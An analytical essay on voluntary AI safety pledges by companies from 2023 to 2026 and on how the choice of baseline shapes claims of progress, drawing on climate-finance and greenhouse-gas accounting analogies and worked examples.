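# Baselines and credit claims in voluntary corporate AI safety commitments

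## What AI companies have pledged, and three ways to judge the result

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to follow certain practices that the law does not require when it builds or releases artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have collected such promises from the leading developers, either as a stopgap until legislation arrives or as a substitute for it. Companies then report what they have done, and officials, campaign groups and researchers try to determine whether the promises made any difference.

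It is hard to tell whether a pledge changed a company's conduct, because some companies already followed some of the practices when they signed. A company that merely continues a practice has kept its pledge without changing anything. Much therefore depends on the baseline, which is the state of affairs against which one compares a company's later conduct. (AI policy documents also use "baseline" to mean a minimum standard.) Four pledges show how little the documents help in identifying that baseline.

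### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights their explicit focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models more powerful than any then existing. Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

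The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight items. The first is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do or help with. Companies promised to do this with their own staff and outside experts for every major release within scope, and to examine biological, chemical and cyber risks, bias, and whether a model can copy itself. Another item is about protecting model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training; anyone who steals them can run the model. A further item, which does not cover text, concerns watermarking, which hides a signal in a picture or recording so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

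They also promised a public report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. Developers usually call such a report a system card, though the commitments do not use the term. The remaining four commitments are to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

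Some of these promises are much easier to date than others. An outsider can find out when a company opened a reward scheme for people who report flaws, but nobody can find out when it began to "prioritize" research, or say with any confidence whether it did so before signing. Even the firmer promises have gaps. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. As worded, the first promise allows a company to release a model even if it dislikes what red-teaming found.

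### Munich and Seoul, 2024

The AI Elections Accord dates from February 2024 and the Munich Security Conference. It deals with one danger only, deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the work of a law and policy institute in New York, counts 27 signatories, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments:

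- to develop tools such as watermarking and content classifiers
- to assess their models for election risks
- to detect deceptive content on their platforms
- to respond to it, for instance with labels
- to share what they learn across the industry
- to publish their policies
- to work with civil society groups
- to educate the public

Openness towards the public was one of the accord's eight commitments, but the accord contained no reporting duty, no agreed measures and no right for outsiders to audit signatories. Senator Mark Warner gave signatories a chance to report when he wrote to them in May 2024, and most answered. The accord's website took progress updates that September, but fewer than half of the signatories submitted any. The Brennan Center observed that a company could gain goodwill by signing without ever accounting for what it did afterwards.

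The British and South Korean governments then announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The sixteen initial signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

Each company's main commitment in the Seoul text was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It also explains how it will check whether a model is near a threshold and what it will do if so. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

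The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item for item. All seven companies that made those commitments in July 2023 signed in Seoul, as did Cohere and IBM, which had joined in September. Those nine had already made the same promises about red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting eight to ten months earlier. If one of them red-teamed a model in June 2024, it fulfilled both pledges. A baseline for measuring what Seoul added must therefore include the earlier pledge.

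### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026

The newest and shortest of the four is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. His administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

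The six agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

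Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord lacks penalties, a supervising agency, a certification process, named auditors and technical standards for what an auditor must test. The day after the signing, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies had already implemented several of the practices.

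On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a body of senior officials from several agencies. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so the report is due in February 2027. The force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and it has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Incident reports are useful, but they record what went wrong, so they are a poor guide to which controls a company had in place on the day it signed.

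The accord got its deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Musk had signed.) CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

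Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does add some, because in January an outsider can ask a company who its auditor is, and it will be awkward for the company not to answer. But some of the promises are less firm than others. The December milestone for internal controls only requires companies to announce a process, which falls well short of having working controls, and the board meeting is only an aim. The reported terms also don't specify what the auditors will test.

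### Starting points, deadlines, reporting and penalties

The four pledges differ a good deal on deadlines and reporting, and hardly at all on the other two points.

| Pledge | Starting point for comparison | Deadline | Reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None | None; the companies intend the commitments to last until regulation covers the same ground | Public reports on significant new models | None |
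| Munich, 2024 | None among the eight commitments | None among the eight commitments | A general promise of openness, with no compulsory reports | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | None | Safety framework by February 2025 | Public account of how the company carries out the pledge, except where this would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets | None |
| White House, 2026 | None | None at signing; officials and companies later agreed on December 2026 and January 2027 | Internal teams and auditors report to a board committee | None |

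Based on the available wording, none of the four requires a company to record what it already does. Two show that their drafters knew about existing practice. The 2023 commitments let a company satisfy the item on rewards for finding flaws by adding AI systems to its "existing bug bounty programs", and the Seoul text describes best practices as "current". Neither text addresses which companies had such programmes or followed such practices.

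A one-page inventory of existing safety practices on the signing date, the day a company publicly joins a pledge, would have settled most later arguments about what was new. Without one, an assessor has to piece together the starting point from old system cards, blog posts and press reports written for other purposes. The company knows its own history far better than any outsider, but it also looks better if the starting point looks low. The auditors of 2026 will not solve this by themselves, because one who arrives at the end of December, three months after the signing, can learn what was in place on 29 September only from the company's records and staff.

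### Fulfilment, progress and effect

People who ask whether a pledge "worked" may be asking about its fulfilment, progress or effect. Fulfilment is the share of pledged practices in place at a given time, regardless of when they began. Progress is the change in practices between the baseline and a later date. Effect is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so an assessor has to estimate it, and this estimate is called the counterfactual.

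A hypothetical company has red-teamed every new model since 2022. In 2023 it signs a pledge to red-team, and in 2026 it is still doing so. It has completely fulfilled the pledge but made no progress since signing. The pledge's effect is unknown. The company might have continued red-teaming anyway, in which case the pledge did nothing. Or new managers might have wanted to drop the tests in 2025 to release models faster, and kept them only because the company had promised in public. In that case the pledge mattered a great deal, even though the company's conduct never changed. Neither a government that cites the red-teaming as proof of success nor a critic who cites the lack of change as proof of failure has enough evidence.

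The same arithmetic works for a pledge with several practices. Suppose that a company had five of eight pledged practices in place when it signed and has seven now, and that a careful assessor thinks it would have reached six without the pledge. The figures are made up, but they show how far apart the answers can lie:

- Fulfilment is 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent.
- Progress is 7 − 5 = 2 practices, or 25 percentage points.
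- The effect is 7 − 6 = 1 practice, or 12.5 percentage points.

Progress minus effect is the change that would have happened without the pledge, here 6 − 5 = 1 practice. This change can also be negative, as in the example of the new managers. Without the pledge, the company would have gone from one practice to none, a change of −1, so the pledge had an effect of +1 even though progress was zero.

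The 2023 signatories promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a similar purpose. Ee and O'Brien took this as "lending weight" to the commitments. The forum counts as progress if the baseline is the signing date, but four large companies are unlikely to have created a joint body from nothing in five days. They may have planned it regardless of the pledge or because they saw the pledge coming, and the launch date alone does not show which.

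Which of the three measures matters depends on who is asking. Someone who uses a model and wants to know whether its developer tested it needs only fulfilment. A legislator choosing between another round of pledges and a statute needs to know the effect. Evidence is most available for fulfilment, which can be judged from present practice alone. It is scarcer for progress, which also requires a record of earlier practice that no signatory had to keep. It is scarcest for the effect, which requires an estimate of what companies would have done without the pledge, and nobody appears to have published one for any of the four pledges.

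## How the choice of baseline decides what counts as progress

Even with perfect records, an assessor measuring a company's progress has to choose a starting point, and most companies have several defensible ones. Governments have argued over the same choice in climate aid since 2009, and their dispute is a good guide to the options.

### "New and additional" climate finance

In the Copenhagen Accord, a non-binding agreement of December 2009, industrialised countries promised poorer ones $30 billion of "new and additional" climate funding between 2010 and 2012, and $100 billion a year by 2020. They did not settle what the money should be additional to. In *Baseline for trust*, written for the International Institute for Environment and Development in 2010, Saleemul Huq, Martin Stadelmann and J. Timmons Roberts explained that poorer countries feared donors would relabel or divert ordinary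 development aid, or pay out what they had already pledged.

Brown University's Climate and Development Lab compared the promise of new climate finance to a country's pledge to cut emissions by 30 per cent without saying whether the baseline is 1990 or 2005. United Nations guidelines let each donor decide what counted as climate finance and why it was new. AI companies that report on their own pledges have much the same freedom.

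*Keeping a Big Promise* assesses eight possible baselines for this money. It judges each one on whether the money goes beyond existing pledges, whether it comes on top of development aid, what it does for the environment, how it affects the distribution of funds, and whether governments could agree on the baseline and run it. The only two options that do well are counting "new funds only" and counting whatever exceeds a "pre-defined" business-as-usual level of aid. When the study applied different definitions to the $30 billion promise, the share that qualified as new and additional ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

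Defining the business-as-usual level in advance matters because a donor that can work out afterwards what it would have given anyway has an incentive to arrive at a low figure. IIED also recommended using projections of business-as-usual aid as the baseline in the short term and, in the longer term, counting only money from new funding sources.

Later calculations show how far apart the answers can be. The aid charity CARE's *How much climate finance is ‘new and additional’?* found that 46 per cent of the climate finance of 2018 was additional to the aid that rich countries gave in 2009, but only 6 per cent was additional to their much older promise to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?*, used a broader measure that included export credits and other less generous finance. Total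 development finance had grown by $43.6 billion since 2009, which was 55 per cent of the $78.9 billion of climate finance that donors reported. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share that was new, because some of the growth may have had nothing to do with climate.

CARE's 6 per cent comes from using an older promise as the baseline. An assessor of the Seoul commitments could likewise use the promises that nine of the signatories had already made to the White House.

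### Eight baselines for an AI pledge

A fixed past date is a day with no connection to the pledge, such as 1 January 2023. An assessor who starts there counts as progress every practice that a company adopted afterwards, even before anyone had proposed the pledge. All companies share the date and none can move it, which is a considerable advantage. But the assessor also accepts whatever conditions existed that day as the starting point. Ruhl and Salzman (2011), in *Gaming the Past*, a study of historic baselines in American regulation, recall that George H. W. Bush campaigned on "no net loss" of wetlands and then made it government policy. Such a goal protects the wetlands that remain but disregards those that farmers and builders have already drained. An AI company that cut back its testing shortly before the chosen date would similarly start from a low baseline, and could present restoring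 the tests as progress.

An assessor who starts from the signing date leaves out all earlier work, including anything a company did because it saw the pledge coming. The date also differs from one signatory to another. Amazon joined the White House commitments in July 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Had both introduced the same practice in January 2024, it would have been progress for Amazon and a pre-existing practice for Apple. (The evidence window, the period from which an assessor accepts documents as proof, is a separate choice and need not begin on the same day.)

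Two other baselines are levels of capability, set by either the company's own best model or the industry frontier, meaning the most powerful model anyone has released. With either baseline, the assessor looks only at how a company treats models above that level. The White House used both in 2023, with rather different results.

An assessor can also draw a standard of conduct from the industry by comparing a company's practices with those of its strictest rival. For carbon markets, Carbon Mechanisms' *Benchmarks to determine baselines for mitigation action under the Article 6.4 mechanism* considers a similar approach, with baselines set deliberately tougher than business as usual so that a project earns credit only for beating a demanding standard. Under such a rule, an AI company that starts well behind would get no credit until it overtook the leader, even if it had improved more than any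 other company.

If the baseline is what the law already requires, the assessor counts only practices that go beyond the law. This suits someone who wants to know which parts of a pledge are voluntary. However, the baseline differs from country to country. It also changes when legislatures pass new laws, so a company can lose credit without changing what it does.

A projected-trend baseline extends a company's earlier rate of improvement past the signing date and counts only improvement beyond that trend as progress. Center for Global Development's *Baselines and Ambition* projected climate finance to 2035 when governments were negotiating a successor to the $100 billion goal. It argued that doubling the goal to $200 billion a year would be a "no-ambition" target. The method is weak because whoever draws the trend also picks the assumptions. The OECD/IEA Climate Change Expert Group found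 little international guidance on business-as-usual projections of emissions. Countries made their projections in different ways and often did not explain them, so outsiders struggled to understand or compare the pledges based on them.

The last of the eight baselines is the counterfactual, which is what the company would have done without the pledge. Only a comparison with this baseline shows the pledge's effect. The counterfactual can differ from the trend, because a new law, a scandal or a rival's accident might have changed the company's conduct anyway.

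People sometimes disagree about baselines because some mean what a company is expected to do and others mean what they want it to do. Partnership for Market Readiness' *Options and Guidance for the Development of Baselines*, a guide for carbon markets, allows for both when it defines a baseline as a scenario of "expected or desired" emissions. A trend or a counterfactual describes what to expect from a company, while the law or its strictest rival's practice is closer to what one might want from it. A company can easily do better than expected and still fall short of what is wanted.

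### One company with ten practices

A hypothetical company signs a pledge that lists ten practices. Seven months before signing, it had four in place. On the signing date it has six, with two more under way, and 18 months later it has nine.

The company has nine of the ten promised practices in place, or 90 per cent, whichever baseline is used. But its progress is five practices if the count starts seven months before the signing, when it had four, and three if the count starts on the day of the signing, when it had six. The gap looks wider in percentages, where the company can truthfully claim an increase of either 125 per cent or 50 per cent.

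If the company would have finished the two practices under way without the pledge, it would have reached eight, and the pledge's effect is 9 − 8 = 1. This assumes that it would have kept its original six and would not have started the ninth. If it would have abandoned both unfinished practices, the effect rises to three. If it would have completed them and started the ninth as well, the effect is zero. The 90 per cent figure is the same in all three cases.

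Using the company's earlier trend as the baseline gives the strangest answer, that the company is one practice behind. It went from four practices to six in seven months, or 2/7 of a practice per month. At that rate, it would have added the remaining four in 4 ÷ 2/7 = 14 months and had all ten well before month 18, but it had only nine. A critic could say that the company slowed down after signing, although two observations are weak evidence of a trend and the last few practices may well be the hardest to adopt.

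For the remaining comparisons, we also assume that by month 18 the law requires seven of the ten practices and the strictest rival has nine.

| Baseline | Practices at the baseline | Nine practices minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months before signing | 4 | +5 |
| Signing date | 6 | +3 |
| What the law requires at month 18 | 7 | +2 |
| Counterfactual, if the two under way would have been ready anyway | 8 | +1 |
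| Strictest rival at month 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Projected trend | 10 | −1 |

The table omits the company's own best model and the capability frontier because they change which models an assessor examines, not the number of practices at the start. The nine practices might look quite different if the company applied only five of them to its newest model.

A net count can also hide losses. If one of the original six practices lapsed after the signing and the company added four new ones, it would have nine, and the table would still show a gain of three. An assessor who keeps the list of practices as well as the total will notice the one that lapsed.

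### The scope clauses of July and September 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which the first seven companies signed, limits any commitment about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The version that eight more companies signed in September instead limits the same commitments to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

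These clauses matter because five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". Those five cover red-teaming, model weights, rewards for people who find flaws, watermarking and public reports. The other three, on sharing information, prioritizing research on societal risks and building socially useful AI, do not.

The two tests are nearly equivalent for a company that already had the best model in the world, but the September test is usually stricter for everyone else. A company whose best model was far behind GPT-4 could release a much better one and still remain below the July threshold, whereas the September wording would cover its next advance. The change made sense because several of the companies that joined in September did not have a model near the frontier. Under the July wording, they could have signed without having any model to which five of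 the eight promises applied.

The September wording is looser in one case. The July text explains the frontier in terms of "currently released" models, while the September text refers to the best model a company has "produced". A company that had finished a powerful model but not released it could argue that the model was already its most advanced, so releasing it fell outside the pledge. Nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters intended this.

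Neither text specifies whether "current" refers to the day of signing or the day a company releases a new model. It could mean either, though the list of named models in the July version supports the first reading. Under the second, the threshold keeps rising. Suppose a single scale could measure a model's overall power, and that at signing the best model in the industry scored 100 and one company's best scored 60. The company then releases four models.

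| New model's score | Industry's best at the time | July test, fixed at signing | July test, rising threshold | September test, fixed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 105 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 80 | 110 | Outside | Outside | In scope |
| 120 | 150 | In scope | Outside | In scope |
| 170 | 160 | In scope | In scope | In scope |

If the threshold rises with each new leading model, the July text covers only record-breaking models, and a company that always stayed just behind the leader would never have to red-team anything under the pledge. A fixed threshold covers more of the market over time, as ordinary models overtake GPT-4. The September text has the same ambiguity. If this company followed its model scoring 80 with a cheaper one scoring 75, the cheaper model would be in scope if the baseline is the 60 from the signing date, but out of scope if it is the more recent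 80. Neither text contains such a scale, so companies may also disagree about whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another.

Lawyers and analysts noticed the narrow scope at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, described the July commitments as generally forward-looking and applicable only to the next generation of models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4. They also seemed to exclude narrow-purpose systems, because these lack GPT-4's breadth. A specialised program for designing molecules might be dangerous without being powerful "overall".

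Read literally, both clauses also exclude the models that companies already had. They cover only models more powerful than an existing one, whether GPT-4 or the company's own best model. Running extra tests on GPT-4 in August 2023, or rewarding people who found flaws in it, would have been good practice but would not have fulfilled a model-specific promise. A signatory that stopped testing its existing models would not have broken one. According to the introduction to the July text, the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but five of the eight required little until a company had a sufficiently powerful new model.

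The watermarking promise could take effect even later. It covers in-scope systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, so a company that was slow to develop the watermark also delayed its obligation to use it.

A company that relies on the scope clause to explain why it published no report on a mid-sized model cannot also cite its work on GPT-4 as proof that it kept the pledge. This is true even though officials probably welcomed better testing of any model, and so close a reading is stricter than the spirit of the commitments. The GPT-4 work is still useful to an assessor, because records of how companies treated their existing models in July 2023 are some of the best available evidence of the baseline, though they do little to show whether companies kept the pledge.

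### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A baseline can also be an amount. On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the first White House announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) introduced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and it is scarce in AI research.

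The words "to date" mean that OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, an amount that does not grow when OpenAI buys more. Many readers understandably missed this. That month, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #14*, that OpenAI had given the team "20% of OpenAI's compute", which suggests a share that would grow with the company's total.

OpenAI has not said how much compute it had secured by that July. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* has since given yearly totals, measured by the electrical power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. If the 2023 figure stands in for the compute "secured to date", the promised 20% was 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 GW.

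| Year | OpenAI's total | Fixed promise | Fixed promise as a share of the total | What a running 20 per cent would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.04 GW | 20% | 0.04 GW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.04 GW | 6.7% | 0.12 GW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.04 GW | 2.1% | 0.38 GW |

By 2025, a running share of OpenAI's compute would have been nine and a half times as large as the fixed amount promised. The 2023 figure used in this comparison is only an approximation. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, treats it as the capacity in use at the end of the year. OpenAI may have had less in July, or may have counted contracted chips that had not yet arrived.

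Measuring in gigawatts also understates how much the promised share shrinks if the promise was for a fixed amount of computation, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, including gains from better hardware. At that rate, a fixed amount that starts as 20 per cent of the total falls to 20 ÷ 4 = 5 per cent after one year and 1.25 per cent after two.

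The phrase "over the next four years" also left unclear how much compute the team would get each year. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source familiar with the team who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or even 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If it meant 5 per cent a year, the promise amounted to 0.01 GW at any one time, about 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's capacity in 2025.

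According to half a dozen unnamed sources in Kahn's article, the team never came close to getting 20 per cent under any interpretation of the July 2023 total. It got a much smaller allocation from the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

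The evidence that the team was short of compute is fairly strong, since several people told Kahn the same story and Leike supported part of it under his own name. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. The company had promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count other teams' work. The four years also run until July 2027, and on the last of the three readings, most of the compute was not due until the final year. A promise that specified the amount in chips or gigawatts and a minimum for each year would have left much less room for argument.

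### Base years in greenhouse gas accounting

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have rules against moving the baseline. The best known are in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard, which uses the term "base year" instead of "baseline" for this purpose. Gage explains in *Determining Baseline Emissions* that a base year is a definite period in the past, whereas a baseline in project accounting can be an ongoing scenario. AI policy would benefit from the same distinction between a starting date and a counterfactual.

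Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2026) summarises the rules for base years. A company must choose a base year for which it has verifiable data and explain the choice. It must have a policy for recalculating that year's emissions, and must recalculate them when its structure changes. Changes of method and the discovery of errors can also trigger recalculation.

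Recalculating the base year is meant to keep the comparison fair. Suppose a company emitted 100 tonnes in its base year and then sold a factory responsible for 30 of them. It now emits 70 tonnes and appears to have cut its emissions by 30 per cent, although the factory is still running under a new owner. Under the rule, the company must also take the factory out of the base year, which lowers the base-year figure to 70 tonnes and removes the apparent cut.

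Ordinary growth, by contrast, does not change the baseline. Climate Leaders, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme with similar rules, did not allow recalculation for "organic growth or decline". If the company with 100 tonnes opens a new factory that emits 20, its base-year figure stays at 100 and it has to report a 20 per cent increase.

The rules leave some discretion over how large a change must be before a company has to recalculate its base-year emissions. Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* notes that the Corporate Standard does not define a "significant" change, but that a Californian registry set the threshold at 10 per cent of base-year emissions and added up small changes. Under the registry's rule, a company that sold three plants, each producing 4 per cent of its base-year emissions, would have to recalculate after the third sale. The GHG Protocol has been revising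 its standard, and at a meeting in May 2025 most members of the working group favoured requiring companies to set a threshold but were split on whether it had to be a number (GHG Protocol, 2025).

An AI company could borrow most of this. A new model is like a new factory. The company has grown, but its baseline should stay the same. A merger or sale, however, is a reason to recalculate the baseline. When SpaceX replaced xAI on the White House's list of signatories, an assessor following the rule would have had to decide whose practices on 29 September 2026 belonged in the baseline.

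Changes of method would come up far more often than mergers, because developers keep replacing their safety tests with harder ones. If a company's model resisted 80 of 100 attacks at signing and a later model resists 60 of 100 harder attacks, the later model looks worse. The remedy is to run the new attacks on the old model. If the old model resists only 40 of them, the company has improved by 20 percentage points. To do this, the company has to keep the old model and give the assessor access to it, which none of the four pledges requires.

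Companies whose models change every few months may prefer to compare each model with the one before, since a two-year-old model may have little in common with the current one. Emissions accountants call the equivalent a rolling base year, and GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #6* (2025) includes the question of whether to keep it. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide how small reductions accumulate. If a company releases a model every three months and spends 10 per cent less time testing each one than the last, each comparison shows only a 10 per cent drop. After six releases, or 18 months, testing time is down to 53 per cent (0.9⁶) of what it was at signing, and only a comparison with testing time at signing would show the full loss.

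## Practices already in place or under way on the signing date

To measure progress from the signing date, an assessor has to find out when each practice began. A pre-existing practice was fully in operation before the company signed. A practice under way was begun, funded or announced before signing but completed later. It helps to split this second class in two, because a company that has hired engineers and built a prototype is much further along than one that has only issued a press release. Practices begun after signing form a fourth class.

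| Class on the signing date | Evidence an assessor needs | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | A dated record of the company using the practice, such as a test report or a rule with an effective date | Accepting an announcement as proof of use |
| Work under way | Dated signs of work or spending, such as a prototype, a contract or new staff | Taking the launch date for the start date |
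| Announced, not begun | A dated promise, and company records that show no work yet | Assuming that nothing was happening because nobody outside could see it |
| Begun after signing | Proof that the practice did not exist earlier, such as an older version of a policy without the rule | Taking the first public mention for the beginning |

A pledge looks best when most practices began after signing, but this is also the hardest thing to prove, because the assessor has to show that the practices did not exist before then. This is often possible for written rules, because companies publish their policies and web archives keep old copies. If a rule is missing from the March copy and present in the April copy, it was added in between. Internal testing leaves no such public record, so an outsider who reads a company's first published test report cannot tell whether the company had run tests before.

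Many claims also combine old and new practices. If a company has watermarked images since 2023 and videos since 2024, the assessor should date the two practices separately. If no date is available, it is better to record "unknown" than to guess. Treating every undated practice as new gives companies a reason to leave out dates.

### What companies were doing before July 2023

The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reported experts' view that the companies' practices already reflected the White House commitments. This is a single judgement about seven companies and eight commitments, so it does little to show when any particular practice began.

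The law firm Slaughter and May expected that the companies already red-teamed their models before release. It noted that several published some information about their models but withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. It wondered whether the commitments would make them publish more than they wanted to.

In March 2023, four months before it signed, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI was therefore already doing external red-teaming and public reporting when it signed, at least for its leading model.

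OpenAI's rewards for people who find flaws are harder to classify. OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme in April 2023, but it paid for ordinary security flaws and excluded cases in which someone had merely got a model to produce harmful text. The White House text mentions rewards for reporting "unsafe behaviors", but it also lets a company comply by adding AI systems to an existing programme. OpenAI's practice was therefore already in place at signing if rewards for security flaws are enough, but only partly in place if the commitment also requires rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour.

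Google was already working on watermarking when it signed. In May 2023 the company said that it was building watermarking into its models, and at the end of August, less than six weeks after the signing, it released SynthID, a watermarking tool for AI-generated pictures. Few companies could design, test and release such a tool that quickly, so the release date alone makes it almost certain that the work began before the signing.

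Evidence from two of the richest signatories does not show what the other five had in place. Inflection, a much younger and smaller company, may have had far less.

The companies' later accounts give little information about which practices predated the signing. In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked signatories for statements about specific actions and new developments, but did not ask when each action had begun. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) wrote that since joining the commitments "we continue to invest in AI safety and security", and cited extensive testing of the company's new Nova models, which took place after the signing. The word "continue" suggests that Amazon had also tested earlier models, but the reply gives no date for that testing.

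Google's answer, which the Brennan Center published in the same file as Schrantz's, traces its commitments to "work that we started back in 2014". That date covers the company's responsible AI work in general, so it doesn't show when any particular practice began. Other entries are easier to date, such as the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that Google helped set up, which launched on 18 July 2024, almost a year after the signing. The answer also lists Google's signatures on the Munich and Seoul pledges as progress on the White House commitments. Signing another pledge is a new event but not in itself a new safety practice.

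Google's accounts of both the White House commitments and the Elections Accord include its seat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a technical standard for recording how a picture, video or sound file was made or edited. Google announced on 8 February 2024 that it was joining, more than six months after it signed the White House commitments and eight days before it signed the accord in Munich. The membership was therefore a pre-existing practice for the Elections Accord but not for the White House commitments.

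### Progress claims under the Elections Accord

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* is the closest thing to a joint report on any of the four pledges. It is presented as an account of what signatories did between the signing on 16 February 2024 and September 2024, but many of its entries fall outside that period. The table sorts fifteen of them, using the companies' earlier announcements where the update gives no start date or only a launch date.

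| Company | Claim | Relevant dates | Class on 16 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Co-founded two bodies that promote provenance standards | 2019 and 2021 | In operation |
| TikTok | Tool with which creators label AI-generated content | 2023 | In operation |
| Meta | Advertisers must disclose AI content in political advertisements | January 2024 | In operation |
| OpenAI | C2PA data in pictures from its generator DALL·E 3 | Early February 2024 | In operation |
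| Truepic | Partnership with Ballotpedia to verify candidates' identities | "Long running" | In operation |
| Meta | Labels on pictures from other companies' generators | Announced as in progress on 6 February, started in May 2024 | Work under way |
| McAfee | Deepfake Detector | Prototype in January, launch in August 2024 | Work under way |
| OpenAI | C2PA data in videos from its generator Sora | Planned on 15 February, still a plan in September 2024 | Announced, not begun |
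| GitHub | Rules on tools for making synthetic disinformation | April 2024 | Begun after signing |
| TikTok | Reading C2PA data and labelling content accordingly | May 2024 | Begun after signing |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million fund for AI education | May 2024 | Begun after signing |
| Meta | Seat on C2PA's steering committee | September 2024 | Begun after signing |
| Anthropic | Clearer ban on election misuse | May 2024 | Older rule, revised after signing |
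| LG | ChatEXAONE, an assistant for office work | August 2024 | Begun after signing, if it counts at all |
| Microsoft | Models that detect AI-generated media | None given | Unknown |

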